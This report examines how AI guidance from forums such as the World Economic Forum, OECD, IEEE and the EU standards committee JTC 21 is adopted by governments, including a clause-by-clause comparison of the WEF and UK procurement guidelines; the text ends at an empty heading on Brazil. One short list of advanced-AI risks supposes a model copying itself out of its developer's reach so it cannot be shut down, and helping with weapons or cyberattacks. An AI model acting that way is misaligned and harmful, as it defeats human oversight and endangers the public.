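# How guidance from nonstate forums becomes government AI rules, and how well it holds up

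## The forums, the kinds of government rule, and how adoption is judged

Governments often base their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) on texts that other people drafted. In this report, a forum is a body outside government, or an expert group with many nonstate members, where companies, academics, campaigners and officials agree on a document, such as a set of principles or a checklist for buyers. That document is the source text. If a ministry or legislature later draws on it, the resulting government guidance, law or recognised standard is the adopted text. The adopted text can differ greatly from the source text, and officials may use the adopted text daily, leave it unused or repeal it.

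### The forums

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, is a not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva and has no power to make rules. It was founded in 1971, and in 2015 the Swiss authorities gave it the status of an international organisation for public-private cooperation, according to its *Our Institutional Framework*.

Six technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Google with its DeepMind unit, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft) founded the Partnership on AI, as the research institute Data & Society (2017) noted when it joined. The Partnership is a non-profit, and its partners now include universities, civil society groups and media organisations. In *About Us*, the Partnership describes itself as "not a trade group or advocacy organization".

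The IEEE Standards Association is the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. People from industry, universities, governments and civil society write its standards by consensus, according to IEEE's *Standardization*. Under the association's operations manual, approval means that the IEEE considers a document to reflect good engineering practice and a consensus of the interests it affects. Compliance with the standards is voluntary.

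The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a mixed case. It is an intergovernmental body that its 38 member countries govern through a Council of ambassadors (OECD, *Members and partners*). But it also runs expert groups, and many of the experts do not work for a government. The groups only advise and cannot issue official guidance on the OECD's behalf, according to the experts' terms of reference (OECD, 2024).

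The OECD's best-known AI text passed from an expert forum to governments within one organisation. More than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's digital policy committee, made up of national delegates, then used the group's final paper to prepare a draft, which ministers adopted in May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation serves as a source text for any parliament that later copies from it. Since 2022 a formal working party, made up mainly of national officials, has overseen the OECD's work on AI policy, with an informal network of experts beside it, according to the OECD's *About AIGO*.

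### What a government can make of a source text

Adopted texts differ in legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by formal status rather than practical effect. This is a sensible starting point because the two often differ.

| Adopted text | Who has to comply | What follows if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Nobody; a government has declared its support | Embarrassment, at most |
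| Non-binding guidance | Nobody; readers may follow it | No direct penalty |
| Mandatory internal policy | The government's own departments | Correction from above, such as a refusal to approve a project |
| Purchasing condition | Suppliers that want the contract | A lost bid, or a breach of contract |
| Statute | Everyone the law names | Fines, orders or lawsuits, depending on the law |
| Recognised standard | Usually nobody directly; companies can take another route | The company has to show in some other way that it meets the law |

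The first two rows are soft law, meaning guidance, principles or commitments that no court or regulator enforces. This includes OECD recommendations, which adhering countries make a political commitment to do their best to follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents to the AI Recommendation. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. Endorsing such principles requires little of a government, but governments sometimes refuse, as the United States and the United Kingdom did with the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

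Guidance goes into more detail, and it can influence behaviour without being law. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyses the AI guidance that 35 American states and Puerto Rico have issued for schools, none of which has the force of statute. Organisations often adjust their behaviour early because they expect enforcement later, and sometimes they are right. For instance, the US Department of Justice made the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which a nonstate consortium wrote, the standard under part of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

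An internal policy formally binds only officials, while a purchasing condition binds companies through their contracts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* classifies laws on government use of AI, such as Kentucky's SB 4, separately because they affect private vendors indirectly. Advice can also become a purchasing condition. Rhode Island's education department advises schools to write a maximum price into their AI contracts, which binds the vendor only if a school district does so.

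Recognised standards are the least familiar kind of rule. A legislature sets a broad requirement, a standards body works out the technical detail, and the law gives some credit to companies that follow the standard, even though following it is voluntary. In the European Union this credit is a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard is assumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into concrete obligations, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) stresses that industry has a substantial role in shaping both.

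Most of what governments have adopted is near the top of the table. In 2021 the legal scholars Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant predicted that soft law would dominate AI governance for the foreseeable future (quoted in *Regulatory Markets*, 2023). The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) classed 42% of the frameworks in Global North countries as non-binding and found that most Global South countries had only soft-law frameworks.

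### Why governments borrow and why forums offer

The most obvious reason for governments to borrow guidance is speed. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) observes that standards, certification schemes and statements of principle have appeared far faster than binding laws, and in greater numbers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Oregon's education department had published guidance by August 2023. A department working that quickly has little time to write guidance from scratch.

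Agencies also lack specialists. When schools closed during the pandemic, most state education departments could not guide their districts through remote teaching and turned to outside resources. Memon and colleagues suspect that a similar shortage of time, money and technical knowledge explains why so many states rely on the same few nonprofits for AI guidance. This is plausible, but they did not test whether poorer departments borrow more. Their statistical comparisons concerned the topics each state covered, which had almost no relation to its spending or politics.

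Shared guidance can also make rules compatible across borders. A company that sells in ten countries would rather work with one definition of an AI system than ten, and governments that want trade have reason to agree on one. One method is incorporation by reference, in which a law names an outside standard instead of restating it. Countries that name the same standard end up with compatible rules. In the OECD Recommendation, adherents undertake to cooperate towards "interoperable governance and policy environments".

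Forums want people with power to read their guidance. The Partnership on AI lists driving adoption and informing public policy among its tasks, right after drafting. Companies that take part may also want to head off stricter rules. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, records that organisations have often used their own guidance and best practice to argue that hard law was unnecessary.

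The same interest is visible in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Some companies go straight to legislators. According to *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), Workday, a large human resources company, reportedly wrote and promoted a model bill, a template for legislators to adapt, and large parts of it appeared in several state legislatures. A commercially motivated draft may still be good, but the motive gives readers reason to look for duties it leaves out.

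### How to tell that a government borrowed

Similar wording in two texts does not prove that one is the source of the other. Both drafters may have copied a third text or paraphrased the same statute. For example, all but one of the 36 school documents cover data privacy, probably because every department could cite federal student-privacy laws.

Software speeds up the comparison but doesn't remove the difficulty. Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 American bills, dating from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, with the Workday template and two other model bills. They split the texts into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored each pair by the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80% or higher. Journalists at The Record, a news site, had already linked six state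 bills to Workday's text. Most of these met the threshold, but Connecticut's SB 2 did not. Oklahoma's HB 3835, which was not among the six, also met it. A different cut-off might well have produced a different list. The researchers had also trimmed bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around certain keywords, so they could have missed matches elsewhere in those bills.

Acknowledgements are much better evidence. The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for AI Policy Development* (2024) credits a toolkit from TeachAI for part of its content, using the words "As adapted from". TeachAI is an education initiative with the World Economic Forum on its steering committee (TeachAI, *Education and Tech Leaders Come Together to Offer Guidance on Integrating AI*). Memon and colleagues found the toolkit's template word for word in Wyoming's text. Together, the credit and the match leave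 no serious doubt that Wyoming used the toolkit. Memon and colleagues also found adapted versions of the template in West Virginia and Utah, and Education Week (2024) had reported at the time that West Virginia's officials drew on the toolkit.

Drafting records can also show where a text came from. The OECD's account of the Recommendation traces the draft to the expert group's final paper and dates each step, so readers don't have to infer the link from the wording.

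A citation is weaker evidence of adoption than it looks, because it shows only that a drafter knew of a text or wanted readers to know of it. Of the 36 school documents, 28 cite TeachAI, but Memon and colleagues identify its template in only three. The states also cite one another 61 times, but only eight of those citations acknowledge something specific that the citing state took. The other 53 are footnotes, reference-list entries and suggestions for further reading.

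When a forum's guidance and a government document share authors, ideas had a route from one to the other. The participant list of the OECD's first AI expert group includes Konstantinos Karachalios, a managing director at IEEE, along with staff of Microsoft and DeepMind. The group therefore likely heard IEEE's thinking, but the list doesn't show which clause, if any, came from it. A lack of shared authors is only weak evidence that a forum had no influence. Of the 22 school documents that name their contributors, 21 cite a nonprofit, but only seven list one as a contributor.

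### Four tests for an adopted text

Once a link between a forum's guidance and a government rule is established, four tests apply to every case of adoption: fidelity, force, use, and coverage of the risks from advanced AI.

Fidelity concerns which duties the government kept, cut or added. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in the US Congress, follows a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law almost sentence by sentence, yet Pham and colleagues found that it omits the model's entire title on data security. A percentage of shared text would not show that omission, or smaller edits such as changing "must" to "should", which removes the obligation but leaves the sentence nearly intact. Governments also sometimes strengthen a text by adding a deadline or a penalty.

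Force means who must comply and what happens if they do not. The table above gives the general answer for each kind of text, but a text can have less force than its kind suggests if it doesn't make clear who is responsible for a duty. Oklahoma's school guidance, for example, assigns the drafting of local AI policy to "District Technology Teams" without specifying which job roles are accountable. A binding rule with the same gap would be hard to enforce.

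Evidence that a rule is being used has to come from practice, such as completed assessments, contracts that contain the clause, company filings and enforcement actions. Publication alone is a poor guide. By 2026 more than half of American states had issued AI guidance for schools, but in surveys by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation that Memon and colleagues cite, only 18% of educators reported receiving any formal guidance from their school administrators, while 59% were using AI for their work. An organisation's report on its own text also calls for some caution. The OECD's 2024 review concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, but the committee behind the Recommendation was also responsible for the review. The test of use also includes whether a rule survives, since a legislature can repeal it or postpone it until it hardly matters.

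The last test asks whether the text deals with advanced-AI risks, the large-scale harms that could come from the most capable models. There are four kinds:

- Help with weapons: a model guides someone with no laboratory training through producing a dangerous virus.
- Major cyberattacks: a model finds and exploits flaws in the software that runs a country's hospitals.
- Loss of human control: a model copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach, and nobody can shut it down.
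- Harm from autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision: trading agents at many banks react to the same false report and set off a crash before any person steps in.

This needs its own test because a text can do well on the other three without addressing any of these dangers. For example, a rule on pupils' data may be faithful to its source, binding and in daily use, but do nothing about a model that can help build a weapon.

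The OECD Recommendation covers the risks of advanced AI only partly. Its 2024 revision added a clause relevant to loss of control, which calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Another passage covers intentional misuse. But the Recommendation does not mention weapons, and it sets no test for dangerous abilities and no point at which a developer should stop. The risks it lists include harmful bias, privacy, labour and intellectual property rights. As of March 2026, existing technical standards did not yet adequately reflect the characteristics of AI agents, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. The code that the G7 governments issued in October 2023 is aimed at developers of advanced models, and its eleven commitments include red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the code is voluntary.

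## Who writes the drafts and who is missing

The people who write a first draft choose its topics and default wording, and later participants mostly react to it. The forums differ in who writes the first draft and who can change or block it afterwards.

### Small teams with outside advice

A small team wrote the World Economic Forum's AI purchasing guidelines. According to the Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), staff of its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution worked with fellows from the UK government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce. Splunk, which sells data-analysis software, convened workshops where officials, academics, civil society groups and companies discussed the main issues. Participants could comment but did not write the text. The work took ten months and included interviews with procurement specialists, according to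 the Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019). The British government helped write the guidelines and was the first to test them, so the UK pilot was not fully independent.

The Partnership on AI depends partly on companies whose conduct it tries to influence. When its founders announced it in 2016, they said they would each contribute money and research and share the leadership with people from outside the industry. Its staff draft guidance with advice from partner organisations, which do not have to follow the result. In 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now resigned, saying that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes.

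### Experts propose, governments decide

At the OECD, an expert group wrote a paper in 2018–19, and national delegates used it to decide the final text. The experts met in Paris, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Dubai. The delegates could change anything in the paper. For instance, they shortened its definition of an AI system by cutting a sentence on how a system perceives its surroundings and builds models of them. A company's expert could therefore influence the starting text but had no vote on the final one. Most of the world's governments had no vote either, because the OECD's members are a minority of countries, and mostly rich ones.

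### Volunteers and national delegations

Volunteers write IEEE standards. In IEEE's individual-based working groups, each member has one vote and must declare any affiliation. A separate group then votes on the finished draft. At least 75% of that group must return a ballot, 75% of those voting must approve, and the working group must answer objections. An academic or a retired engineer can take part, but the procedure suits people whose employers pay for their time.

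European standards take a longer path. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked them for the standards that companies would use under the AI Act. A draft normally goes through five steps:

1. A working group writes it. Experts join through a national body, but in the working group they speak for themselves and their employers. An editor collects the comments and proposes which to accept.
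2. Commission officials check the draft against the law.
3. The national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes, notes that people outside the national bodies can comment too.
4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote again.
5. The Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does following it give a company a presumption of conformity.

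In the third and fourth steps, a committee of each national body's members, called a mirror committee, decides the country's position. Drafts can fail these votes. The first finished draft, EN 18286 on quality management, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

EU law also gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. Their experts join the technical discussions and have what CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2024) calls a "right of opinion", but they cannot vote. Even so, the small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for two of the most important standards, on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness.

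Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of private standard-setting, predicts that influence goes to those who hear of proposals early and whose national body presents a unified position. Büthe and Mattli expected this to favour European companies over American ones, since American standard-setting is split among rival organisations. JTC 21 fits the prediction about early information better than the one about national unity. An American multinational with offices across Europe can join several national bodies, while a small German firm has only DIN.

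### What the head counts can show

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21. Some Commission officials can open the list on the committee's online platform, but it shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The two main counts of the committee's membership seem to contradict each other.

The first, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others named in colleagues' posts and a few from conference profiles. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society, and the other 29 fell outside these groups. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms.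 The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

The sample covers people who advertise their role, or whose colleagues do. The Commission put the total number of members at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias, but consultants have more commercial reason than civil servants to mention standards work online. News coverage left out the caveat that this was a sample. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gave the 55% as a share of "the 143 members taking part".

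JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness did the second count, using a questionnaire launched in March 2025. It received 146 responses from 195 eligible members and observers, though ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The data do not establish this, because the 49 people who did not answer could easily turn a narrow majority into a minority. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

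Both counts could still be roughly right, because they may have classified consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because they need not disclose their clients. If many consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, they were not counted with companies there. Without the consultancies, the company share in the LinkedIn sample is 38%, so everyone else is in the majority.

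Published membership lists from the national mirror committees, which decide how each country votes, are firmer evidence because they do not depend on self-reporting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members. But few national bodies publish such lists, and these three may not be typical.

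None of these figures measures who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafts and at most five write them. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, and neither account shows how common such cases are, but they suggest that a count of seats understates the influence of anyone who can pay staff to attend every meeting.

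Smaller groups are missing largely because taking part is expensive. Experts usually pay for their own travel. EU grants help, but ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only AI. One participant from a non-profit also waited nine months for access to documents. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the 14 governments that answered the question had no contact point for small firms, societal groups or academics who wanted to take part. Job applicants, benefit claimants and others whom high-risk AI systems will assess mostly take part only through organisations that represent them.

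### The capture argument and the reply

Capture means that rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. The capture argument against these forums is that sellers help write the buyers' rules and will keep out whatever is expensive for sellers. The World Economic Forum was open about the commercial motive. It wrote that companies are generally wary of stricter purchasing guidelines, but that "common-sense frameworks" can overcome governments' reluctance to buy and "open new markets for companies". This motive doesn't establish that Deloitte, Salesforce or Splunk weakened the guidance. Establishing that would require the drafts from before and after their contributions.

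JTC 21 has such drafts, but outsiders cannot see them because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential. Participants also may not reveal who said what. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) treated the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership as a significant issue, because the finished standards become part of EU law. In its February reply to the inquiry, the Commission had argued that drafts have no legal effect and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission may be right on the law, but the confidentiality makes the capture argument very hard to prove or refute.

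The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Microsoft employee who had edited it also edited JTC 21's work on the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard under the AI Act. The standard addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 decided to write its own standard, and the Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable. But the argument delayed the work by more than a year, and the committee still went through the international text line by line to see what it could keep.

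Defenders of the forums reply that officials lack the expertise to write such texts alone and can edit whatever they receive. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know the industry. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to those rules, but it doesn't explain why consultants should be allowed to keep their clients' names secret.

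The two halves of the reply are also in tension, because an official who knows too little to write a clause may not notice that one is missing. Kenneth Abbott and colleagues, in *Competence versus Control* (2020), treat this as a general dilemma for anyone who governs through others. Capable helpers gain leverage from their capability, and tight control tends to make them less useful. Their theory predicts that a government that borrows expertise will lose some control over the result unless it pays for its own expertise.

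The Commission has paid for some. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. Seven officials have observer status in JTC 21 but do not draft. The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November with the decision *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

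Even so, the Commission can mostly only refuse the text. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials wrote that they were not responsible for the content that standards bodies produce, only for reviewing and endorsing it. Refusal gets harder as deadlines pass. The first deadline for the AI Act standards was April 2025, and the Commission later moved it to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). OECD delegates had more freedom, since they could rewrite the experts' paper themselves. A purchasing officer in a small agency is in the weakest position, because they can edit the World Economic Forum's guidelines freely but probably have no specialist to ask. The reply to the capture argument is therefore weaker for the buyers whom the purchasing guidelines were meant to help than for the Commission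 or the OECD.

Better review leaves open who should make the decisions. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable", so someone has to decide, for example, how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool. Galvagna (2023) warned in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* adds that wider consultation helps little if nobody has to act on it. Their objection would hold even if every company involved behaved impeccably, because engineers would still be making a choice that legislators left open.

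## World Economic Forum purchasing guidelines in the United Kingdom and other pilot countries

On 20 September 2019 the World Economic Forum released *Guidelines for AI Procurement* (2019), a white paper for public officials who buy AI. It contains ten guidelines, each with a few principles and explanatory notes. By the end of that month the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence, a unit set up by two ministries, had published its own draft guidelines, as Say reported in *Office of AI publishes procurement guidelines* (2019). The UK Government published the final version, *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), on 8 June 2020. The Forum released *AI Procurement in a Box*, its toolkit for other governments, the same month.

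The UK government credits a World Economic Forum project with starting its guidelines. Sabine Gerdon, an Office for AI official on secondment to the Forum, was a lead author of the Forum's toolkit and one of three people on the British delivery team. The two teams probably borrowed wording from each other. The toolkit warns buyers against burdens that would deter "Voluntary, Community and Social Enterprise" suppliers, and the UK guidelines have nearly the same sentence. The quoted phrase is a British administrative term that does not appear in the 2019 white paper.

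### How the ten guidelines changed

The UK authors reordered the guidelines and merged or split several of them, so the numbers no longer match.

| Forum, 2019 | UK, 2020 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the problem, not the solution | 6 | Names British buying routes |
| 2. Define public benefit and assess risks | 4 | Adds social-value guidance; drops citizen panels and transparency reports |
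| 3. Fit the purchase into a wider AI strategy | 1 | Little change |
| 4. Put laws and codes of practice in the tender | 7 | Drops the full legal review; carries codes into the contract |
| 5. Check that the data is available | 3 | Drops the ban on bidders keeping data |
| 6. State the limits of the data | 3 and 9 | Moves part of the check to the scoring of bids |
| 7. Use a diverse, multidisciplinary team | 2 | Drops human rights from the list of expertise |
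| 8. Focus on accountability and transparency | 7 and 8 | Drops the contesting of decisions |
| 9. Keep the supplier engaged after the sale | 10 | Little change here; end-of-life terms appear later in the text |
| 10. Keep competition fair | 5 and 8 | Drops the licensing requirement |

The most serious loss is contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. In 2019 the Forum advised any buyer whose algorithm would decide on people's rights or benefits to describe how those people could contest the result. The UK guidelines omit this advice and do not mention appeals or redress. The closest passages recommend oversight that allows scrutiny of a system and enough transparency to give users confidence in it. Neither is much use to a claimant whose application the system has refused. The UK draft of September 2019 had a heading on "mechanisms of accountability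 and transparency", which is absent from the final version.

The same clause is missing from the World Economic Forum's own toolkit, apparently by accident. A sentence about explainable systems breaks off after "you should think carefully about", and the rest of the passage, including the advice on contesting decisions, is gone. The heading above it still contains the word "contestability". Someone probably dropped the text during layout. That would not explain the British omission, because the whole guideline was rewritten for the UK version.

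The duty missing from the UK guidelines remains in the World Economic Forum's workbook, a set of checklists in the toolkit. Buyers use it to check whether the tender requires a way to appeal and whether people who are harmed can get redress. The UK guidelines refer readers to the toolkit for more detail, so a diligent official could still find the duty in the workbook, but one who read only the guidelines would not know it was missing.

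Other cuts also reduced the role of people outside the buying team. The Forum wanted the first risk assessment to cover "affected communities", and it suggested citizen panels and transparency reports as safeguards. The British assessment covers user needs, public benefit, and human and socio-economic impacts, but it leaves out both safeguards, which the Forum had offered only as examples. A less noticeable change probably matters more. The Forum wanted a "risk owner with decision-making power" to accept each risk, while the UK guidelines require the team to agree on the risks and the response to them, without specifying who has to agree.

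The UK version also changed the reason for avoiding black boxes, which are systems whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Under the Forum's text, public bodies cannot rely on black boxes to justify decisions affecting citizens' rights. Under the UK version, the buying team should understand the results, and so should rival suppliers, who might take over the system later. Explanation thus changed from something a government owed the public to mainly a part of good contract management, which may be why nobody noticed that the right to contest a decision had been removed.

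The UK guidelines softened the Forum's position on licensing, but by less than the headings suggest. The Forum's heading was "require open licensing terms", while the UK guidelines say only that good practice "could involve" open standards and royalty-free licences. But the Forum's own explanatory note, which was weaker than its heading, already used "could involve". The UK guidelines more clearly weakened the Forum's next paragraph, which called for contracts to be fair to both sides and to require royalty-free licensing of anything the vendor controlled. They kept the call for fairness but dropped the licensing requirement, along with a clause securing the buyer's ability to reverse-engineer an obsolete system so that it could be maintained without the vendor.

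The Forum set detailed conditions for sharing data with bidders, including a signed undertaking, a deletion date and written confirmation of deletion. It said governments should "in no circumstances" let vendors keep the data afterwards. The British guidelines replaced these conditions with a reminder to follow data-protection law, give every bidder the same data and consider non-disclosure agreements.

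Despite these losses, the UK government also made several substantive additions. It linked the guidelines to the Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012, which makes buyers consider the wider benefits of a purchase, and to the equality duty in the Equality Act 2010. Both laws bind public bodies regardless of the guidelines, so the references create no new obligation, but they alert buyers to an enforceable duty they might not have connected with software.

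The more practical improvement is a second half that guides the buyer through planning, publishing the tender, choosing a supplier and managing the contract. These four stages were already in the September 2019 draft. The section on managing the contract includes end-of-life terms, which settle what happens to the system and its data when the contract ends. Another passage makes the department liable for how it uses the system and the supplier liable for areas such as technical quality and security. The UK guidelines also cover a case the Forum had missed, in which a supplier uses AI to deliver something the buyer never thought of as an AI purchase.

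The Forum suggested in 2019 that buyers consider requiring suppliers to accept independent audits. The British guidance repeats this idea in wording that is no stronger. The workbook goes further than both by recommending that the tender itself require suppliers to agree to third-party audits.

The toolkit gained material of its own in 2020. Under a new principle, buyers should secure access to the data that a vendor's system uses and produces, with shared ownership of the outputs as a minimum. Another addition ranks uses by risk, from spam filters at the bottom to policing and social services, which need "particular scrutiny". Three of the toolkit's four boxes describe Google's products or practices, such as its model cards, short documents on a model's performance and limits. The British guidelines have no such examples. Google Cloud's head of AI policy is among the toolkit's contributors.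 None of this removes a duty, and model cards are sensible to request, but buyers learn what good documentation looks like from a company that may be bidding.

The adopted text is non-binding guidance, even though it uses the word "must", for instance on setting up oversight. The government aimed it at central departments and allowed other public bodies to follow it too.

### The charge that the guidelines spot problems without solving them

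The first detailed criticism came within weeks of the white paper. In *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, procurement law specialist Albert Sanchez-Graells reviewed the Forum's ten guidelines. He praised the advice on checking data before going to market but concluded that most of the rest was "an issue-spotting instrument rather than [...] a guidance tool". Buyers would learn which hard questions they had to settle, such as who should own a retrained algorithm, but not how to settle them.

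Scholars still disagreed about how administrative law should deal with opaque algorithms and what data-protection law requires of fully automated decisions. The Forum had in effect passed these questions to purchasing officers writing tenders. Sanchez-Graells considered that naive and possibly misleading, because an official might believe that a paragraph in the tender had dealt with the problem. He also doubted that most public bodies understood their data well enough to follow even the good advice. Hiring consultants to fill the gap could create conflicts of interest if they later bid for the contract.

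He wrote about the Forum's version and noted that the British draft had much the same content, with some principles narrowed to fit UK law. The later final guidelines, from June 2020, address part of his criticism.

He had said that buyers would need a second layer of guidance on running the purchase. The four stages provide some of this, as do the named framework agreements through which departments can buy. He had objected to asking bidders for client references, since new companies have none. The UK government dropped the references, though suppliers should still give examples of how they have applied their ethics policies. He had also pointed out that copying laws into a tender achieves nothing, because they apply anyway. The British text focuses instead on including codes of practice in the contract "where suitable". That is a better use of a tender, since a voluntary code can bind a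 supplier once it is a contract term. There is no evidence that his post prompted any of these edits.

The UK guidelines were weaker on the harder questions. On ownership, they say that buyers should consider whether they or the supplier ought to own new intellectual property and who could make best use of it, which is a slight rephrasing of the question he had complained about. He had also found the Forum's single sentence on contesting automated decisions inadequate, and the UK government left it out. The UK version therefore improved the parts that a procurement specialist could improve but avoided the disputed law. Even an unanswered question in a guideline alerts departments to an issue they may otherwise never consider.

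Two of his proposals went beyond redrafting. He suggested that governments gain experience first with uses that have little effect on individual rights. The toolkit's risk ranking is compatible with this, but neither it nor the UK guidelines tells departments to start with low-risk uses. He also wanted a compulsory central register of AI projects. The UK later piloted an Algorithmic Transparency Standard, under which public bodies publish information about their tools. This meets part of the same need, but it did not come from the procurement guidelines.

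The ownership problem has become more pressing as more software runs on suppliers' own servers. Sanchez-Graells, in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, quotes advice that new code in such a service cannot be separated from what the supplier already owned, so the buyer should obtain a licence rather than ownership. He warns that public contracts could fund prototypes that remain privately owned, and that the supplier's exclusive rights could then justify giving it the larger contract without competition. The 2020 guidelines offer little protection against this because their main defence against dependence on one vendor is an explainable system that another supplier could continue, which does not help if that supplier has no right to run it.

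### Use and survival in the United Kingdom

The Food Standards Agency and the business department tested the guidelines, according to *Pilot*, the World Economic Forum's web page on the British trial. On the same page, the digital minister, Caroline Dinenage, urged public bodies around the world to adopt them. Sanchez-Graells had advised other governments to wait for evidence. Such a pilot is useful for finding unclear passages. Comparing contracts awarded with and without the guidelines would help show whether they improve purchases.

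*Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* (2023) describes a later project at the Food Standards Agency, one of the pilot bodies. The agency and its supplier, Cognizant, built a tool to predict which food businesses were more likely to break hygiene rules, so that local councils could inspect those first. The paper does not mention the procurement guidelines, and this may not have been the project in the Forum's pilot. But the agency worked in much the way the guidelines recommend. It ran three assessments, covering AI risk, the effect on stakeholders, and privacy. It also gave named groups responsibility for decisions, checked the model for bias with a software tool called FairLearn, and had a person check each predicted rating before anyone acted on it.

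The agency never put the tool into use, for what it called "multiple reasons and competing priorities". It also reported that some of the people involved were not ready for an AI tool and that they judged accuracy differently. Because the tool never went live, the agency had not fully tested whether businesses could contest a result or obtain redress, a safeguard also missing from the UK guidelines. One project cannot establish a pattern, and the testing may have been incomplete simply because people can only appeal against a system that makes live decisions. Still, the case suggests that appeals get attention late unless someone insists on them early, most obviously in the tender.

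Another British example has a similar limitation. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Driving artificial intelligence adoption through procurement* describes how the agency that oversees vehicle testing uses AI to find garages that may not be testing vehicles properly. The case study first appeared in the Forum's workbook in June 2020, so the drafters collected it while they were writing, and it cannot show what buyers did after reading the finished text.

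The guidelines have lasted, at least on paper. The government's web page still carried them in November 2025, dated 8 June 2020 and with no notice of withdrawal. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* promised updates as the use of AI developed, but the text has changed less than the circumstances around it. The PDF edition names the 2015 regulations as those most likely to apply, though the Procurement Act 2023 has since replaced them for new purchases. It also mistakenly repeats the fourth guideline's title above the tenth. These faults are small, but an official who notices the outdated law has reason to question the rest of the document.

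### Brazil and the other pilot countries

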